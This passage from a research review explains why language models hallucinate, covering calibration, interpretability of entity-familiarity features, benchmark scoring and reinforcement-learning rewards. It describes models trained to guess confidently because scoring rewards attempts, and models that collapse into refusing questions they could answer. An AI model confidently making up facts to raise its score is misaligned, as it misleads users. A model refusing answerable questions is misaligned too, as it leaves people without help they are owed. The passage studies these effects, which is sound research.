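Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the training loss, much as Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining keeps δ small. If a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, adjusting the confidence would lower the loss, and training should find that adjustment if it is easy to learn. The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning use other objectives, so the argument doesn't imply that models will be calibrated after them.

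In one comparison, the researchers tested the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through preference tuning. The preference-tuned version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This weakens any claim that imitation during supervised fine-tuning causes assistants' overconfidence, though the comparison covers only one set of models and one set of demonstrations.

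When base models reasoned in writing before answering math problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was lower than its accuracy. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with an assistant that reasons first would therefore mix the effects of reasoning and post-training.

Poor calibration doesn't by itself mean more hallucination. Suppose that a base model gives one answer a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each, and that each answer is right exactly that often. If the model picks its reply according to these probabilities, it is right 0.3² + 7 × 0.1² = 16% of the time. Now suppose that post-training makes it always give its favorite answer. It is now wildly overconfident, with 100% confidence and 30% accuracy, but its false replies have fallen from 84% to 70%. (These numbers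 are invented.)

After fine-tuning, a developer can no longer detect a guess by asking the same question several times, because the assistant repeats the same answer. It would be easier to decide when the base model should abstain.

Correcting a model's probabilities doesn't make it say "I'm not sure" in the right places. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still expressed certainty more often than doubt when the researchers set the temperature to its maximum.

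### Signals for unfamiliar names

The imitation argument depends on models having an internal sign of knowing an answer, and calibration suggests that they do. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if, before it writes the first word, it has information about which answers it is likely to give. They trained small add-ons to Qwen base models to predict the spread of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated.

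Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict directly whether they could answer a question. A model trained on trivia could also tell to a useful degree which math, code and story-completion questions it could answer, although its stated probabilities were often off. To check whether such a model had only learned which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

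Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

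Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features made this distinction for all four types of entity, and the clearest ones were in the middle layers.

The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but the features also affected the chat model that Google had fine-tuned from it. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest chat model, with 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities. It sometimes declined to answer without any intervention. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and, in one case, made the model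 invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

These interventions were around twice the usual magnitude of the network's activity at that point, so they may have pushed the model into an unnatural state. In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" feature, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

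The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the entity's name in later parts of the network, which need that attention to look up facts about the entity. Dang and colleagues saw attention to names fall when they fine-tuned on unknown facts, so the two findings may involve the same mechanism, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A model may not accurately report a signal inside its own network. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones, and the features changed this only slightly.

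### Declining by default

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, published a related study of the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model completed it with "pickleball". When they asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

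Anthropic's researchers traced the assistant's apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features active in nearly any conversation switch these on, so the assistant declines by default, a result Anthropic calls counterintuitive. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and let the model reply "Basketball".

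Anthropic's researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words like "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

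The researchers' example of a natural hallucination involves a familiar name and an unfamiliar fact. They asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

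This suggests that the signal often tracks whether a *name* is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact. An assistant that relies on this signal would tend to hallucinate about moderately famous people, whose names are familiar enough to prevent a refusal but whose papers or birthdays the model hasn't learned. Ferrando and colleagues' method can't rule this out, because they also sorted entities rather than individual facts.

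According to these findings, pretraining supplies both the plausible guess, such as pickleball, and much of the information that the name is unfamiliar. It does little to make a base model act on that information, because the text the model learned from would have named a sport. Fine-tuning can connect the information to a refusal, as Google and Anthropic seem to have done. Becker and colleagues' model refused far less often after training on demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts, which suggests that such training weakens the connection.

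### What a fair comparison needs

In Anthropic's example, the same network produced both the guess and the refusal. "Operating as a base model" meant only leaving out the conversation format, so the contrast shows how much the form of a prompt can matter, but not how the actual base model behind Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves. If researchers give unfinished sentences to the base model and questions to the assistant, they could mistake an effect of the prompts for an effect of post-training.

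Researchers can't reliably compare how often a base model and an assistant abstain by giving both a bare question, because the base model may respond with more questions. They usually add a few examples with answers, but these are also demonstrations for the base model to imitate. It will rarely abstain if every example has a confident answer, and if some are answered with "I don't know", it may abstain at a similar rate.

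The TruthfulQA results show how large this effect can be. Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts: the six examples alone, the examples plus the instruction to decline when uncertain, and the instruction alone. This table gives the share of false replies from the largest models.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71.6% | 48.5% | 23.1 points |
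| Examples and instruction | 56.2% | 14.8% | 41.4 points |
| Instruction only | 43.0% | 33.5% | 9.5 points |

The apparent benefit of supervised fine-tuning is four times as large with one prompt as with another. Across prompts, GPT-3's rate of false replies varied by almost 29 percentage points, while its share of true and informative replies stayed between 23% and 25%. The prompts mainly changed how often it gave a false reply instead of an uninformative one.

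A higher error rate after post-training is also ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten facts, attempted more questions or given longer answers. Comparing an assistant with a base model like Olmo 3's, which has already trained on questions with answers, may understate what the first fine-tuning demonstrations change.

For a fair comparison, researchers would ask one model the same questions at each stage of its training. They would give every version the same permission to abstain, in several prompts, and count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately. They would also need to record which facts the base model knew, to distinguish new guesses from forgotten facts. They could then compare the versions at equal numbers of attempts by having each answer only the questions on which it is most confident. If the assistant still made more errors, a greater tendency to answer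 couldn't be the reason.

The TruthfulQA tests meet several of these conditions. They use the same questions and the same permission to decline, and they score truth and informativeness separately. But they cover misconceptions instead of rare facts, and the models tested date from 2022.

Nakkiran and colleagues more recently compared base and post-trained models on the same questions, with the same number of worked examples. They measured confidence and accuracy but not how often each model abstained when allowed to. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the preference-tuned version of Mistral states more falsehoods than its base model or just repeats the same ones more consistently.

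## Why later training does not remove guessing

Later training could teach an assistant to abstain, so neither explanation implies that a finished assistant has to guess. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three made up an expansion, one of them an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. In their 2026 paper, they attribute the continued guessing mainly to how developers score their models.

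### When a guess pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

If an error costs *L* points, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only when

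*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The threshold is 75% when *L* = 3, as in the earlier example of Goldberg's scoring scheme, and 50% when *L* = 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average with a penalty of 3 but earns 0.2 with a penalty of 1. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive as *L* = 3.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Several of the ten test mathematics, programming or following instructions, so they could encourage a model to make up a person's birthday only if the habit of always answering spreads from those tasks to factual questions.

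### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to show how scoring can discourage developers from reducing hallucination. A model answers each question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

The researchers scored each model with and without an error penalty of 1, first with the plain question and then with the scoring rule added to the prompt. Each cell in this table gives the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

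| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

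The first column shows plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut this share from 28% to 9%, but accuracy fell by 10 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but subtracting even 0.6 points per error would be enough to favor it for all four models.

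Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every score, including plain accuracy. But plain accuracy has no error penalty, so abstaining cannot raise the score, and the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The last column is therefore the fairer test of whether stating the rule makes abstention worthwhile.

Stating the rule also changed how often the models abstained, without any further training. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without the check. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the researchers prompted it to make its best guess. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question, even though the prompt included the penalty.

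Kalai and colleagues also gave the same questions to o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with and without an instruction to guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

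The results on the plain questions are similar to OpenAI's 2025 figures, with o4-mini getting more questions right than GPT-5-mini but also far more wrong. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini gets slightly more right.

The table also gives a rough measure of how selectively GPT-5-mini abstained. When instructed to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions but got only about an additional 6% right, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct. Without that instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Its abstentions therefore reflected useful information about which questions it couldn't answer.

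### How reinforcement learning removes abstention

Developers can use a score to choose between versions of a model, or directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers can run controlled experiments to test how the second use affects a model.

GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each question several times and raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives eight replies, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If right answers score 1 and all other replies score 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the abstention and the five wrong answers less likely. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the average is −0.375, so the abstention, which still scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely.

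If none of the eight replies is right, they all score zero under the first rule, and training on that question changes nothing. Training discourages abstaining through questions the model sometimes gets right, and it causes guessing on questions the model never gets right only if this effect generalizes to them.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement finetuning can increase guessing. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as one with a key number missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer. On one set of these math problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30%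 before training to 8% after. The other three models refused at most 1% of the same problems after training.

The training data contained only math, but refusals also became less common on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This is good evidence that a habit of answering can carry over from problems with checkable answers to factual questions.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded the model for refusing those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unsolvable math problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly changed until unsolvable problems made up 30% of the data.

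The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the study included no answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Recognizing that nobody could answer a question is also easier in some ways than recognizing that one hasn't learned a particular person's birthday.

*TruthRL* (2025) compared the two kinds of reward. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when abstentions and errors both scored −1, but continued at a meaningful rate when abstentions scored 0. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, scores of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50% for every question (*L* = 1). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the score for abstaining adjustable. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%.

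Some developers penalize abstention. On answerable questions, *Abstain-R1* gives a wrong answer 0 points and "I don't know" −1, to stop the model from declining too often. Under that rule, a model that can tell a question has an answer scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, even if it is certain to be wrong. It earns credit for abstaining only on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Such a reward could teach a model to spot unanswerable questions while leaving it just as likely to make up a fact such as someone's birthday.

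### When errors cost something

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing errors in training can push a model toward refusing everything, including questions it could answer.

The problem starts when answering every question would lose points on average. A perfectly rational test-taker would skip the doubtful questions and answer the rest. But whether a network answers depends partly on parameters that all questions share, so losing points on the hard questions also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

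The strength of the learning signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has almost stopped answering is very slow to start again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect weakens by the same factor. The average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering, so the collapse looks like improvement on a training curve.

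In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters later began to answer again, as the theory predicts. The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary transformers in general, so they show only a risk. But the starting condition seems easy to meet. With *L* = 3, a model that answers everything loses points unless it is right more than 75% of the time, and none of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA was that accurate.

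The usual form of GRPO can also undo the chosen penalty, because it divides each reply's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. When only one reply in a group attempts an answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues calculate that a developer who sets *L* at 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would then be training toward one of 50%.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar all-or-nothing response when they rewarded abstention instead of penalizing errors. They trained a small model on grade-school math problems and gave it a fixed reward for "I don't know". At the start of training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. As long as an attempt earned more reward on average than abstaining, no run ended with the model abstaining on most problems. When the reward for abstaining was high enough in comparison, every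 run did. In both studies, the outcome depended heavily on the model's *average* chance of being right, while the threshold rule requires a separate decision for each question.

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question in training and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The model scores 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *c*² if it is wrong, so it does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. When developers deploy the model, they withhold answers below a chosen confidence. In their experiments, Che and colleagues found that this method improved accuracy and calibration while increasing the number of questions answered.

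### Whether benchmarks are to blame

Rewarding only correct answers can clearly teach a model to guess. It is much less certain that public benchmarks are responsible for the guessing of finished assistants. In OpenAI's 2025 announcement of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues themselves wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark run after training doesn't change the model's parameters. It can affect later models only if developers choose data, methods or rewards to improve their scores on it.

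The SimpleQA experiment shows that developers have an incentive to reject a useful safeguard, but not that any developer has done so for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on plain SimpleQA questions, so developers will sometimes accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

Changing the scoring rule also doesn't give a model the ability to apply it. The negative scores with stated penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that the four models misjudged their chances of being right or didn't act on them. Che and colleagues' results suggest that naively training with such penalties may fail too. Stated rules are also limited because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be.

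Some scoreboards now give models credit for not guessing. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations. Accuracy on its test of factual knowledge counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding guesses on the same test counts for 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The effect of this weighting depends on how the model already performs. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and abstains on the others. If it answers one more question correctly, the accuracy part rises by 10 units and the other part falls by 5, because its errors are divided by fewer missed questions. The net gain is 5 units. If it answers wrongly, it loses 10. One more guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right, which is the threshold for *L* =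 2. The rest of the index gives little or no credit for abstaining, so the index as a whole still rewards attempts.

### How often current models guess

The factual test is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

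wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model with a high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make many false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model is wrong on 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8%, so it is wrong on at most 8% of all questions, but it presumably knows far less.

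Even a model that followed a sensible threshold perfectly would have a rate above zero. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 questions, gets 630 right, and abstains on the other 300. Its rate is the 70 wrong answers divided by the 370 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 19%. A rate of 4% therefore suggests a very cautious model, which may withhold answers that have a good chance of being right. Checking this would require making the model guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

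The spread makes it hard to argue that gaps in pretraining force an assistant to guess at any particular rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, after Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), yet it guesses on most of the questions it misses. A lack of knowledge can't explain why it guesses so much more often than Gemini 4 Argon.

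Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Google's fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Developers probably have considerable control over how often their models guess. But these comparisons involve different models, and the newer ones may also have learned more facts, so OpenAI's gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model can abstain more often without losing correct answers.

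The figures don't show whether imitation or reward is responsible, because either could produce any of these rates. A developer could get a low rate by writing "I don't know" into the fine-tuning answers wherever the base model fails, or by penalizing errors in reinforcement learning. A high rate could come from demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know, or from a reward that treats abstentions as failures. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers of frontier reasoning models have not documented their reward functions, and outsiders don't know what demonstrations they used either.

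Some of the spread may not come from training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate nearly triples from medium to high effort, though the model is the same. More reasoning may help the model find a candidate answer, which it then gives, or may help it answer the easier questions correctly, which leaves harder ones in the denominator.

To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to start from one base model and vary both. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on answers the model already knows and another on answers it doesn't, then train each with and without an error penalty. Becker and colleagues varied the demonstrations, and Shi and colleagues varied the training problems and the reward for refusing them, but nobody seems to have combined the two approaches. If the copies differed in how often they guessed after fine-tuning but guessed about equally often after training with the same reward,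 the choice of reward would matter more for the finished assistant than the choice of demonstrations.
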